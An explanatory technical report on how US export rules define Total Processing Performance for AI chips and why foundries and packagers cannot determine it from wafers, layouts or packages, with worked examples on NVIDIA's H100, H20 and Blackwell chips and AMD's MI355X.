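# Why Total Processing Performance cannot be read directly from wafers or packages

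## What TPP measures, and what a chip factory and a packager handle

Total Processing Performance (TPP) is the number US export rules use to decide whether a chip counts as an advanced AI chip. It measures the most arithmetic a finished chip can do per second, weighted by how many bits wide the numbers are. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Department of Commerce office that writes these rules, compares TPP with fixed thresholds, and a chip above them generally needs a licence to be shipped to China and a list of other countries. A foundry processes silicon wafers to another company's design. A packaging company, or OSAT (outsourced semiconductor assembly and test), takes the dies, the rectangular chips cut from those wafers, and mounts them in their housings. Both ship chips across borders, so both need to know whether a chip exceeds the thresholds, but neither has its TPP. A foundry's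 records cover manufacturing processes, die areas and wafer counts, while a packager's cover dies, memory stacks and finished packages. TPP also depends on how many arithmetic circuits the designer leaves switched on and how fast it lets them run, and much of that is set after the wafer has left the factory.

### The legal definition

The definition belongs to entry 3A090 of the Commerce Control List, the catalogue of goods whose export the US restricts. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) recast the entry into its present two-tier form, partly to simplify the calculation after companies complained about its complexity. The full text appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), where a technical note gives the formula:

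TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation, summed over all processing units on the chip.

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third (D = A × B + C). Neural networks consist mostly of this operation repeated. Chip datasheets conventionally count it as two operations, a multiplication and an addition, which is why the TPP formula includes a factor of 2. So 2 × MacTOPS is normally the TOPS or TFLOPS figure (trillions of integer or floating-point operations per second) that a vendor advertises.

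The bit length is that of the widest input to the multiplication, not that of the running total. A chip that multiplies 8-bit numbers and adds up the results in 32 bits counts as doing 8-bit arithmetic. Multiplying by bit length makes different number formats roughly comparable, since a circuit that handles one 16-bit multiplication per cycle can often handle two 8-bit ones instead. The rule's example is a chip that reaches a TPP of 4,800 with either 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits.

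When the formats give different results, TPP is the highest one. A chip with modest 16-bit performance and very fast 8-bit circuits gets its TPP from the 8-bit circuits, even if the buyer never uses them.

The rate used for TPP must also be the one for dense arithmetic, which excludes any speedup from skipping multiplications by zero. Many AI chips can skip these multiplications when the zeros fall in a regular pattern, and vendors often advertise the resulting higher speed. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes NVIDIA's version, which requires at least two of every four neighbouring values to be zero.

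"Theoretical peak" can mean two different rates. The technical note requires the maximum rate theoretically possible, but then assumes this is the highest rate the manufacturer claims for the chip in its literature. If a chip's circuits could run at 2 GHz but its brochure lists 1.5 GHz, the physical maximum is a third higher than the claimed one. In practice people use the claimed rate, because hardly anyone outside the design company could calculate the physical maximum. When one company designs a chip and another makes it, the designer publishes the brochure.

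For a chip built from many identical compute units (NVIDIA calls them streaming multiprocessors, or SMs), the definition turns into a simple product:

TPP = 2 × enabled compute units × multiply-accumulates per unit per cycle × clock × bit length

If the clock is in gigahertz, dividing the result by 1,000 expresses it in trillions. Because the factors are multiplied, a 10% error in any one of them causes a 10% error in TPP.

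### A worked example: the H100

NVIDIA's H100 is a useful test case because the company has published nearly all the factors. NVIDIA (2022) lists a die area of 814 mm², 80 billion transistors and 144 compute units. The SXM version, designed for large AI servers, has 132 of those units enabled.

Each unit of the previous chip, the A100, did 1,024 multiply-accumulates per cycle on 16-bit floating-point numbers (FP16). According to NVIDIA, an H100 unit runs at four times that rate on 8-bit floating-point numbers (FP8), because wider circuits double the rate and the narrower format doubles it again. An H100 unit therefore does 4,096 per cycle. It has four tensor cores, the blocks that do matrix arithmetic, so each core does 1,024 per cycle. The first generation of tensor cores, in 2017, did 64 per cycle, though on 16-bit numbers.

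The clock is about 1.83 GHz. The product then goes as follows:

- 132 units × 4,096 = 540,672 multiply-accumulates per cycle
- × 1.83 billion cycles per second ≈ 989 trillion per second, which is the MacTOPS figure
- × 2 ≈ 1,979 trillion operations per second
- × 8 bits ≈ 15,832

NVIDIA's H100 datasheet lists 3,958 TFLOPS for FP8, with an asterisk marking this as the sparse rate. The dense rate is half that, 1,979, which matches the calculation. Using the sparse rate by mistake gives a TPP of 31,664, twice the legal value. The 16-bit line gives the same TPP as the 8-bit one, since 1,979 sparse TFLOPS is about 989.5 dense, and multiplying that by 16 gives 15,832. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, at 67 TFLOPS, would give only 2,144, which does not count under the rule because the tensor cores score higher.

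This match is weaker evidence for the clock than for the other factors, because dividing the published rate by those factors also gives 1.83 GHz. The A100 offers a rough cross-check. Its published 312 TFLOPS over 108 units implies a clock of 1.41 GHz, and NVIDIA credits higher clocks with a gain of about 1.3 times between the two chips, which again gives 1.83 GHz. But the same datasheet implies a clock of about 1.98 GHz for the 32-bit circuits. A chip can have more than one peak clock, and none of them is visible on the die.

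NVIDIA's launch material shows how late the chip's speed is settled. In March 2022 the company gave the die area, transistor count and unit counts without qualification, but labelled every performance figure preliminary. The dense FP8 rate later fell slightly, from 2,000 to 1,979 TFLOPS, while the 32-bit rate rose 12%, from 60 to 67 TFLOPS. The number of units and the number of 32-bit circuits in each stayed the same, so the clock speed must have changed.

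### Performance density and the thresholds

A limit on TPP alone would be easy to get around by using several small chips instead of a large one. The rules therefore also use performance density, which is TPP divided by the area in square millimetres of the logic dies made with non-planar transistors. Current in these transistors runs through a raised fin or a similar three-dimensional shape. Leading foundries adopted them at about the 16/14 nm process node (generation of manufacturing technology). The H100's performance density is 15,832 / 814, or about 19.4.

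The thresholds come in two tiers:

- The upper tier, 3A090.a, takes in any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and any chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density of 5.92 or more.
- The lower tier, 3A090.b, takes in chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, and chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

Chips that their makers neither design nor market for data centres fall outside both tiers as long as their TPP stays below 4,800.

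A data-centre chip with a TPP just under 4,800 needs a die of more than 811 mm², about the size of the H100's, to drop from the upper tier to the lower. To avoid the lower tier as well, it would need about 3,000 mm², but lithography machines can't print a single die much above 850 mm². With one modern die, a data-centre chip avoids both tiers only if its TPP is below 1,600, or if its TPP is below 2,400 and its die is larger than a minimum that rises with TPP from 500 to 750 mm². Die area, the denominator of performance density, is the only part of this calculation that a foundry knows exactly, and the foundry can't work out the numerator, TPP, from area alone.

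Other rules also use TPP. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), applications to export chips to China get a case-by-case review instead of a presumption of denial if TPP is below 21,000 and memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s, among other conditions. The exporter supplies the TPP figure, and an independent US laboratory must confirm it on finished products. In November 2026, the Bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) introduced controls on data centres that sell computing power to companies based in China. A summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), puts the limit at 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, or about 758 H100s, and lists no change to the chip thresholds among the rule's main changes.

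The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced one predecessor of TPP, composite theoretical performance, with another, adjusted peak performance. The new measure counts only 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, because operations on short words had inflated the older figure. Both measures, like TPP, were calculated from the vendor's specifications.

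### From design file to driver

A chip like the H100 passes through nine steps, and at least four kinds of company, before it has the TPP on its datasheet.

The designer's engineers describe the circuits in code, and software turns the code into a geometric drawing of every layer of the die, usually in a format called GDS. This design file determines how many compute units the die physically has, how many multiply-accumulates each can do per cycle, and in which number formats. The designer sends the file to the foundry, so the foundry in a sense holds several TPP factors, but as billions of polygons with no labels to identify which ones form multipliers.

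The foundry or a specialised mask shop then makes the masks, the glass plates that carry the pattern of each layer. Mask-making adjusts the shapes so that they print correctly, but it does not change the logic or any TPP factor.

Then the foundry processes the wafers, which takes months. A 300 mm wafer has room for about 60 dies the size of the H100's. They all have the same design, but no two come out exactly the same. Some have defects that disable a compute unit or two, and some have transistors that switch faster or leak more current than those on neighbouring dies. Processing limits the number of working units and the clock speed but doesn't set either.

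In the probe test, needles touch the contacts of each die while it is still part of the wafer, and a tester runs patterns through the circuits. The foundry or a test company operates the tester, using a test program and pass criteria set by the designer. The test produces a map of good, bad and partly good dies. Partly good dies can still become products because the designer can have faulty or surplus units permanently switched off with fuses.

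Dicing, the sawing of the wafer into separate dies, is mechanical and does not affect TPP. A packager or the foundry's own packaging division usually does it.

Packaging mounts the die on a substrate and connects it to the outside. For an AI chip, it also means placing stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the processor. The packager can see how many stacks it attaches (five for the H100, although the die has connections for six), but memory isn't part of the TPP formula. The number of processor dies does count, because the definition sums over everything in the finished chip. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that NVIDIA moved to several dies per package in 2024, as its dies reached the size limit of lithography. If a package holds two equal processor dies, each accounts for half the TPP, but an inspector can't tell from a die on the wafer how many will go into one package.

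In the final test, the packager or a test company runs the packaged chip at operating speed, under realistic voltage and temperature, again using the designer's program. The test sorts the chips into grades, which determine which product each chip may become.

Next, a contract electronics manufacturer solders the package to a board with its power supply. The H100 goes onto either an SXM module that may draw up to 700 W or a plug-in card that NVIDIA specifies at 350 W. With less power, a chip generally sustains a lower clock speed.

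The last components are the firmware and the driver. Firmware is the low-level software on the board that sets clock speeds, power limits and available features. The driver is the program that the server's operating system uses to communicate with the chip. The designer writes both and can change them after the sale.

Because a foundry or packager may not know a chip's TPP, the rules let it clear the chip with a figure from an approved designer's datasheet. If it has no such figure, the rules use an estimate of the transistor count instead.

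| Step | Who usually does it | TPP factor that the step fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Design file | Designer | Compute units present on the die; multiply-accumulates per unit per cycle; bit lengths |
| Masks | Foundry or mask shop | None |
| Wafer | Foundry | None, but it limits working units and clock |
| Probe test | Foundry or test company, with the designer's program | Working units, and often enabled units |
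| Dicing | Packager or foundry | None |
| Packaging | Packager or foundry | Number of processor dies in the sum |
| Final test | Packager or test company, with the designer's program | Enabled units, if still open; the clock that each grade can reach |
| Board | Contract manufacturer, to the designer's specification | None, but its power supply limits the clock |
| Firmware and driver | Designer | Clock in use; any limits on features |

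## Arithmetic units and number formats: what the design file shows

The design file gives the foundry every multiplier on the chip, but only as unlabelled polygons. If the foundry could find and count the multipliers, it would know, before processing any wafers, how many compute units the chip has and roughly how many multiply-accumulates each can do per cycle. Counting the units is fairly easy, but working out what each unit does per cycle, and in which number formats, is much harder, and the file doesn't contain all the information needed.

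### From polygons to gates

Designers send layouts in one of two file formats, GDSII or its more compact successor OASIS. Both describe the die as a collection of cells. A cell is a reusable piece of the drawing, made up of polygons, each on a numbered layer, and instructions for placing copies of smaller cells inside it. A cell may be a single logic gate of a few dozen polygons or a whole compute unit containing millions of gates.

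A layout file has no list of gates, no wiring diagram, no clock speed and no description of what any block computes. To find out which points on the die are connected, someone has to trace the metal shapes that touch. Cells have names, and a descriptive one would reveal a multiplier, but the designer can replace the names with meaningless strings before sending the file without changing the printed die.

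To get from shapes to function, an analyst first needs a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. Outsiders have to extract it from a physical chip. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026) reviews 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering and describes five stages. The analyst removes the package and strips the die layer by layer, photographs each layer with an electron microscope, stitches and stacks the images, has software label the wires and transistors, and finally traces the connections. Dust and uneven etching cause errors, and a perfect result takes several samples of the same chip. Academic work lags far behind production. Only four of the papers deal with the finned transistors of modern chips, and none deals with their successor, the gate-all-around transistor, which AMD already uses in the compute dies of its 2026 MI455X.

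A packager that wanted a netlist would have to take this route, since it receives dies and not layouts. The foundry can skip the first four stages because it has exact polygons instead of blurry photographs and knows what each layer number means. Software can recognise a transistor wherever a shape on the gate layer crosses one on the active layer, and then follow the metal from there. Designers routinely run this extraction, with rule files from the foundry, to check that a layout matches the intended circuit. So a foundry could obtain a netlist with almost none of the errors that academic researchers face.

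### Counting compute units in a photograph

Analysts can count compute units from a photograph of the die, without a netlist, because designers lay out one unit and copy it across the die. Analysts look for the regular rectangles of on-chip memory, which sit in the same place in every unit, mark out the smallest repeating pattern, and count the copies. They usually check the result against the maker's block diagram. A photograph of an H100 die should show 144 units. AMD's white paper on its 2025 MI355X describes eight compute dies, each with four arrays of nine units, so a photograph of one die should show 36. These counts include units that designers switch off after manufacture.

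Counting the copies is even easier in a layout file, because the placement instructions normally record them. If the designer has flattened the file into a single set of polygons, the repetition is still visible in the shapes.

Repetition also reduces the remaining work, because a foundry would only need to analyse one of the H100's 144 units and multiply the result. Each unit has fewer than about 560 million of the chip's 80 billion transistors. A die photograph doesn't help with this analysis, because gates on a leading-edge chip are too small for an optical microscope to resolve. People who work from photographs therefore take the operations per cycle from the maker's literature.

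### Finding the multipliers

According to *Highway to HAL* (2019), a paper on the open-source release of the netlist-analysis program HAL, a flat netlist lacks descriptive labels, module boundaries and module hierarchy. The analyst therefore has to work out which gates belong together.

Arithmetic circuits do leave traces in the design file. An adder passes a carry from each bit to the next through a chain of gates that is easy to recognise. *Stealing Maggie's Secrets* (2023) is a case study of a netlist recovered from an FPGA, a chip whose logic can be reconfigured after manufacture. The researchers searched for carry chains first, then added the surrounding logic to form candidate adders and counters. Much of the rest took manual work. More than 5,000 gates formed a single mutually dependent group, and the team picked out by hand 615 gates belonging to five interfaces.

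Multipliers have a recognisable structure too. *ReVEAL* (2025) extracts the gates that feed a multiplier's lowest and highest output bits, identifies the small adders among them, and uses a neural network to infer the architecture, with a library of verified multiplier designs as templates. But it starts from a circuit already known to be a multiplier, so someone must first separate that circuit from the rest of the design.

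The most impressive result so far is *RTLREX* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, November 2026), in which a language model chose which analysis tools to run on a netlist, proposed a readable description of the circuit and revised it after each failed check. The system recovered all 30 netlists of a standard benchmark and proved each description correct for every possible input. One of the circuits has 830 input bits and computes the sum of 13 products. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, the first tensor cores, from 2017, multiplied two 4×4 matrices. That amounts to 16 sums of four products each, so the benchmark circuit sums more products than any one of them.

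Tensor cores are still harder to analyze than the benchmark circuits. The 30 circuits contain no storage elements, whereas a tensor core spreads its work over several clock cycles with registers in between. The benchmark circuits also do integer arithmetic. Tang and colleagues did recover floating-point operations, including 8-bit and 4-bit ones, but from complete input-output tables with at most 16 input bits. Nobody can write out a complete table for a circuit with hundreds of inputs.

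A company trying to get a chip under an export threshold would have good reason to obfuscate its design, and Karadağ and colleagues excluded research on obfuscated circuits from their review. Even for ordinary circuits, they found no end-to-end automation, and human experts still have to interpret the intermediate results. A foundry with a capable team could probably identify the multipliers in one cooperative customer's design, but doing so for every customer would be much harder.

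### One multiplier array, several formats

Even if the foundry has found the multipliers, it still needs to know their bit width. This is harder to determine in modern AI chips because the same circuits handle several number formats.

Take two 16-bit integers and split each into an upper and a lower half, so that a = 256a₁ + a₀ and b = 256b₁ + b₀. Their product is then

ab = 65,536 a₁b₁ + 256 (a₁b₀ + a₀b₁) + a₀b₀.

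A 16-bit multiplication can be built from four 8-bit multiplications and some additions. An array of four 8-bit multipliers can therefore do one 16-bit multiplication or, if it bypasses some of the adders, up to four separate 8-bit ones. But four separate multiplications need eight 8-bit inputs, or 64 bits, while the 16-bit multiplication needs only 32. If the wires into the array carry 32 bits per cycle, only two of the multipliers get new inputs and the other two sit idle. Matrix units share inputs among many multipliers, which reduces this limit but doesn't remove it. The input limit is a large part of why halving the bit length typically doubles the rate instead of quadrupling it.

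A floating-point number consists of a sign, an exponent and a significand (its significant digits). To multiply two of them, a chip adds the exponents and multiplies the significands, so only the significands need a multiplier. Counting the implicit leading bit, the significand has 11 bits in FP16, 4 in the more precise of the two common FP8 formats, and 2 in FP4. One version of the 6-bit format FP6 also has a 4-bit significand, so a designer can run FP6 on multipliers built for FP8 or widen the FP4 circuits to take it. According to SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, FP6 shares circuits with FP8 on NVIDIA's B200 and with FP4 on AMD's MI355X.

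Control wires select between such modes. For small circuits, Tang and colleagues fix the control bits at each combination of values in turn and fit a separate formula to each. Even in these circuits, number widths can be hard to determine. In one, their system couldn't determine whether an intermediate sum was signed until it tested two neighbouring values. A sum of 511 contributed 511, but a sum of 512 contributed −512, which is how a signed 10-bit number overflows.

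Even a full list of modes wouldn't give the operations per cycle. A multiplier can accept new inputs every cycle only if the registers and scheduling logic around it can supply them, so the analyst has to understand those too. A format's name can also be misleading. For the MI355X, AMD lists 8,192 operations per cycle per compute unit for both 8-bit and 4-bit integers, although 4-bit floating point runs at twice that rate.

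Some advertised formats have no dedicated circuits. AMD's MI300X supported TF32, a format NVIDIA introduced for AI work, in hardware, but the MI355X emulates it in software with 16-bit arithmetic. NVIDIA advertises 200 TFLOPS of emulated 64-bit matrix arithmetic for its Rubin chip, compared with 33 TFLOPS from the chip's 64-bit circuits. Conversely, firmware or drivers can keep customers from using a mode that the circuits support.

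### How the choice of format changes TPP

TPP multiplies the dense rate by the bit length, so a narrower format raises TPP only if the rate grows by a larger factor than the bit length shrinks. If halving the bit length doubles the rate, TPP stays the same. If it triples the rate, TPP rises by half, and if it leaves the rate unchanged, TPP halves.

The table gives the product for each format on five recent chips, which together cover all the cases. The products are calculated from the makers' published rates, converted to dense rates per chip where necessary.

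| Chip | 16-bit float | 8-bit float | 6-bit float | 4-bit float | 8-bit integer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA B200 | 36,000 | 36,000 | 27,000 | 36,000 | 36,000 |
| NVIDIA B300 | 36,000 | 36,000 | 27,000 | 54,000 | 1,500 |
| NVIDIA Rubin (preliminary) | 64,000 | 140,000 | 105,000 | 140,000 | 2,000 |
| AMD MI355X | 40,300 | 40,300 | 60,400 | 40,300 | 40,300 |
| AMD MI455X | 80,500 | 161,000 | 120,800 | 161,000 | Not listed |

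The B200's rate doubles from 16 to 8 bits and again from 8 to 4, so its Total Processing Performance is 36,000 in all three formats. Only FP6 gives a lower figure, because it runs at the FP8 rate with fewer bits.

The B300, which NVIDIA also calls Blackwell Ultra, breaks the pattern. NVIDIA's specifications for eight-chip servers imply 4.5 petaFLOPS (4,500 TFLOPS) per chip for dense FP8 and three times that, 13.5 petaFLOPS, for dense FP4. TPP is therefore 36,000 at 8 bits and 54,000 at 4 bits. NVIDIA's technical article on the chip gives higher rates, 5 and 15 petaFLOPS, which would make the 4-bit TPP 60,000, but the ratio is still three.

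The same article lists the B200 and B300 generations with the same manufacturing process, transistor count (208 billion) and number of dies. A foundry that knew only those three specifications couldn't tell the two chips apart, even though the B300's TPP is 50% higher. The layouts must differ, since NVIDIA redesigned the tensor cores, but the foundry would have to analyse the circuits to learn what the changes do.

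NVIDIA also slowed some formats between these two versions. The 8-bit integer rate of an eight-chip server fell from 72 to 3 quadrillion operations per second (both sparse), and its 64-bit floating-point rate fell from 296 to 10 TFLOPS. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* describes this as a trade-off for faster FP4. Neither reduction lowers TPP, which now comes from FP4. But anyone who measured a B300 with 8-bit integers alone would get a TPP of about 1,500, below the lowest export threshold of 1,600.

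The usual way to estimate a dense rate, halving the advertised sparse rate, also fails for this chip. Its sparse FP4 rate is 18 petaFLOPS, the same as the B200's. Half of that is 9 petaFLOPS, a third less than the true dense rate.

The MI355X has its highest TPP in FP6. AMD's brochure lists dense rates of 5.0332 petaFLOPS for FP8 and 10.0663 for both FP6 and FP4. Taking FP6 as 6 bits, the chip's TPP is about 60,400, half as much again as any other format gives. A foundry that found the 16-, 8- and 4-bit modes but missed the 6-bit one would put the TPP a third too low. For the next-generation MI455X, AMD lists FP6 at the FP8 rate, so FP6 gives a lower TPP than the 8-bit and 4-bit formats.

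The two 2026 designs also have comparatively slow 16-bit arithmetic. Rubin's FP8 rate is more than four times its FP16 rate, and the MI455X's is four times. Calculating TPP from the 16-bit multipliers would work for the H100 but would miss about half of the TPP of these two designs.

### The Commerce Department's remarks on design files

In the explanation that accompanied its January 2025 rule, the US Bureau of Industry and Security said it understood that contracts could forbid a foundry to analyse confidential material such as a design file, even though such analysis would give a clearer picture of the chip's use and performance. It also noted that assessing performance from a design file can be challenging in any case.

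The Bureau gave no examples of such contracts and didn't explain the technical difficulty. It also worried more broadly that customers might misstate what their chips can do and that foundries couldn't adequately check. It concluded that controls would work better if they used quantities a manufacturer can verify. A foundry knows the process node immediately, and it can establish the transistor count by talking to the packager. This reasoning led to the transistor-count test in the current rules.

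The technical remark seems right for early 2025, and the evidence on multi-format circuits supports it. It may not stay true for long, given what Tang and colleagues achieved less than two years later with a general-purpose language model and a set of analysis tools. Contracts are a separate obstacle that better software would not remove. A government could require foundries to analyse designs anyway, but customers, some of whom compete with each other, would then have to accept that their supplier studies their most valuable secrets.

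### What a willing foundry could work out

Suppose the customer agrees and the analysis succeeds. The foundry would find that the H100 design has 144 compute units, each doing 4,096 FP8 multiply-accumulates per cycle, for a total of 589,824. Multiplying that total by 2 and by 8 bits gives a TPP of about 9,440 for every gigahertz of clock speed.

This figure is a fairly tight upper limit. NVIDIA enables 132 of the H100's 144 units, so at the chip's actual clock of about 1.83 GHz, the foundry's figure would be 17,270, compared with a true TPP of 15,832. The foundry wouldn't know the clock or the number of enabled units, and it couldn't rule out that software disables a mode. These unknowns might not matter for a chip this large, because the H100 design passes the 4,800 threshold at any clock above 0.51 GHz, or above about 1 GHz with half the units switched off.

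The ceiling is looser if the foundry has found the multipliers but can't tell how the designer feeds data to them. A multiplier for the 4-bit significands of FP8 could in principle split into four multipliers for the 2-bit significands of FP4. A cautious foundry would therefore have to assume four FP4 operations for every FP8 operation, which doubles the TPP calculated from FP8. The B200 performs only two FP4 operations for every FP8 operation, and the B300 performs three, so the foundry's figure for the B200 would be twice the true one.

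For chips near a threshold, the factors missing from the layout file determine whether the chip reaches it. A design with a ceiling of 3,000 per gigahertz reaches 4,800 at 1.6 GHz. Some AI chips run faster than that and some slower, and the layout file does not determine which the finished product will do.

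## Enabled compute units: one die sold at several performance levels

The GH100, the die inside NVIDIA's H100, has 144 compute units, all of which a foundry would see in the layout file. The finished products have 132, 114 or 78 of them enabled. Each unit NVIDIA disables lowers TPP, but the foundry makes the same wafer for all of these products.

### Defects and spare units

Wafers pick up small flaws during processing, such as a dust particle or a badly etched hole, and a flaw in the wrong place ruins a circuit. The simplest yield formula assumes that defects land independently, with an average density D per square millimetre. A die of area A then has A × D defects on average, and the share of dies with none at all is

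Y = e^(−A × D)

*100x Defect Tolerance*, a blog post by Cerebras, cites a reported density of about 0.001 defects per mm² for TSMC's 5 nm process. Cerebras makes wafer-sized AI chips and competes with NVIDIA, and TSMC is the Taiwanese foundry that makes the H100. At that density, an 814 mm² GH100 die would have 0.81 defects on average. About 44% of dies would have no defects, 36% would have one, 15% two and 5% more than two, so roughly 27 of the 60 dies on a wafer would be flawless. At the same density, 90% of 100 mm² dies would be flawless.

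Real defects tend to cluster, which leaves more dies free of defects. A common correction replaces the formula with (1 + AD/α)^(−α), where a smaller α means stronger clustering. With α = 2, the flawless share rises from 44% to 51%, so NVIDIA would still have to throw away about half of its dies if it sold only flawless ones.

A defect doesn't have to ruin the die, because the 144 compute units are interchangeable. Each takes up at most 5.7 mm², and a die with one faulty unit still has 143 others. Suppose the units cover half the die and a defect anywhere else makes it unusable. The usable share is then e^(−0.407), or 67%, multiplied by the chance that there are enough spares to cover the faulty units, which is practically 1. That gives 40 usable dies per wafer instead of 27. The real figure is probably higher, since there are spares outside the compute units too. According to NVIDIA, the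 H100 SXM uses 50 of the die's 60 MB of L2 cache and 10 of its 12 memory controllers.

The practice is decades old. Willison, a software developer who summarised the Cerebras post, gives the example of Intel, which sold its two-core Core Duo of 2006 as the single-core Core Solo if one core was faulty.

The H100 SXM's 12 spare units are far more than the defects seem to require. NVIDIA lays out the units in pairs, and all its published counts are whole pairs. If each defect disables a pair, the H100 SXM can tolerate six defects. At the density above, only about one die in 43,000 would have more than six, so most H100s have working units switched off. NVIDIA hasn't explained the margin. It may have planned for a worse defect rate, and some units work but run too slowly or use too much power. The H20, NVIDIA's cut-down version for the Chinese market, has 78 units enabled and 66 switched off.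 Defects account for almost none of those 66, since the average die has less than one defect.

A foundry with a perfect defect map would therefore know the maximum number of usable compute units on each die, but not whether the die would be sold as an H20 or an H100.

### Fuses

Fuses, which are tiny conducting links on the die, record the designer's choice. During testing, a pulse of current permanently changes the resistance of selected links, so that each link stores one bit. When the chip powers up, a small circuit reads the bits and keeps the disabled units out of use. Fuses can also hold other limits. Lenovo's *CPU Configuration* guide refers to a "fused value" for the maximum boost clock of AMD's server processors.

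An inspector looking at a wafer sees all the units, because the foundry printed all of them. The fuses used to disable units may still be intact. Even after they are blown, someone who exposed them under an electron microscope would need the designer's key to know which bit controls which unit. Packages with different numbers of enabled units can have the same size, contacts and memory stacks, and a product name on the lid only helps someone who already has a trustworthy specification for that product.

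Software running on a chip can count the enabled units but doesn't normally show where they are. Chen and Patel (2026), in *Dissecting Nvidia Blackwell*, encountered this problem with the B200, a package of two large dies. Two B200s that look identical to software can have different physical units disabled, and the number disabled can differ between the two dies of one package. Chips and Cheese's *Nvidia's B200* describes the chip as having 80 units on each die, with 74 enabled, for a total of 148 enabled units. Chen and Patel timed memory reads from every unit and found two groups whose read times differed by more than 300 clock cycles. In their chip, the enabled units split 78 to 70 between the dies, although they call part of that assignment a guess. If they are right, a packager can't assume that each die contributes half of the TPP.

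Even companies that power up the chips can miss a disabled block. In February 2025, NVIDIA acknowledged that under 0.5% of its RTX 5090, 5090D and 5070 Ti graphics chips had one fewer ROP, a block that writes finished pixels, than specified. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia explains the missing ROPs* reports that the chips had passed inspection and gone into cards from Zotac, MSI, Gigabyte and NVIDIA itself. TechPowerUp (2025) noted that an affected card had passed quality testing at both NVIDIA and Zotac. The fault reduced graphics performance by about 4% and, according to NVIDIA, had no effect on AI work, so it wouldn't have changed TPP.

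### The GH100 family

The table compares the full die with three products made from it. The rates are dense, in trillions of operations per second.

| Version | Enabled units | Die area | Transistors | FP16 | FP8 | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full die (not a product; calculated at 1.83 GHz) | 144 | 814 mm² | 80 billion | 1,079 | 2,159 | 17,270 |
| H100 SXM | 132 | 814 mm² | 80 billion | 989.5 | 1,979 | 15,832 |
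| H100 PCIe | 114 | 814 mm² | 80 billion | 756.5 | 1,513 | 12,104 |
| H20 | 78 | 814 mm² (inferred) | 80 billion (inferred) | 148 | 296 | 2,368 |

The two H100 rows come from NVIDIA's datasheet, with the sparse rates halved. The University of Tübingen, which runs H100s in its computing cluster, lists the same rates.

Mujtaba reports in *NVIDIA's China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* that NVIDIA never disclosed the H20's number of units, and that the figure of 78 came from an entry in a public benchmark database. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Exploiting What NVIDIA Profilers Hide*. They recovered the separate activity counters of every unit on real chips and found 78 units on the H20, along with the expected 132 and 114 on the two H100s. In one of their tests, they ran a program with 128 equal pieces of work, and 50 of the H20's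 units received two pieces while the other 28 received one, which also gives a total of 78 units.

The rates come from a reseller's prelaunch listing, reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *New Nvidia AI GPUs designed to get around US export bans*. Liu (2026), in *Think Before You Grid-Search*, uses the same FP8 figure and reached 89% of it on a working H20 cluster. Wang and colleagues found that the chip's matrix circuits reached about 88% of their 16-bit peak.

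The evidence strongly suggests that the H20 uses the GH100 die. It belongs to the same Hopper generation, and its 60 MB of L2 cache and six memory stacks match the full GH100 and exceed what the H100 SXM uses. The H20 therefore isn't simply a way to sell the worst dies, because it needs working cache and memory circuits that an H100 doesn't need.

Under the export rules, disabled units add nothing to TPP but still count as die area, so switching off most of a large die lowers both its TPP and its performance density. *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) described the H20 as straddling the limits on both measures. Its TPP of 2,368 is 1.3% below 2,400, where the lower tier begins for chips of low density. Its density is 2,368 / 814, or 2.91, and a density of 3.2 would put it in the lower tier despite its TPP. With the same TPP, a die smaller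 than 740 mm² would have exceeded that density.

NVIDIA also sells the GH100 in other products. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same arithmetic performance, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). Liu lists the H800, an earlier model for China, with the H100's full FP8 rate. The H100 NVL has 132 enabled units, like the SXM version, but *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) gives its dense 16-bit rate as 835 TFLOPS, for a TPP of about 13,360. That is 16% lower than the SXM version's TPP, so even an exact count of enabled units is not enough to determine TPP.

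### From the H100 to the H20

The H100 SXM has 6.69 times the TPP of the H20. Unit count explains part of that:

15,832 / 2,368 = (132 / 78) × (throughput per unit on the H100 / throughput per unit on the H20) = 1.69 × 3.95

Each enabled unit of the H20 does about a quarter of the work of an H100 unit. The difference between the SXM and PCIe versions of the H100 is more typical. The SXM version has 1.31 times the TPP of the PCIe version because it has 1.16 times as many enabled units and runs at 1.13 times the clock speed.

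A lower clock can't explain the H20. According to Wang and colleagues it runs at 1,979 MHz, and Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, a paper by NVIDIA engineers, give 1,980 MHz as the H100's general boost clock. The reduction also depends heavily on the type of arithmetic:

| Dense rate (TFLOPS) | H100 SXM | H20 | Ratio per chip | Ratio per enabled unit |
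|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP8, tensor cores | 1,979 | 296 | 6.7 | 3.95 |
| FP16, tensor cores | 989.5 | 148 | 6.7 | 3.95 |
| TF32, tensor cores | 494.5 | 74 | 6.7 | 3.95 |
| Ordinary FP32 | 67 | 44 | 1.5 | 0.90 |
| Ordinary FP64 | 34 | 1 | 34 | 20 |

Performance in the three tensor-core formats fell by the same factor, ordinary 32-bit performance per unit hardly changed, and 64-bit performance fell almost to zero. This looks like a limit specific to the tensor cores and a separate limit on the 64-bit circuits.

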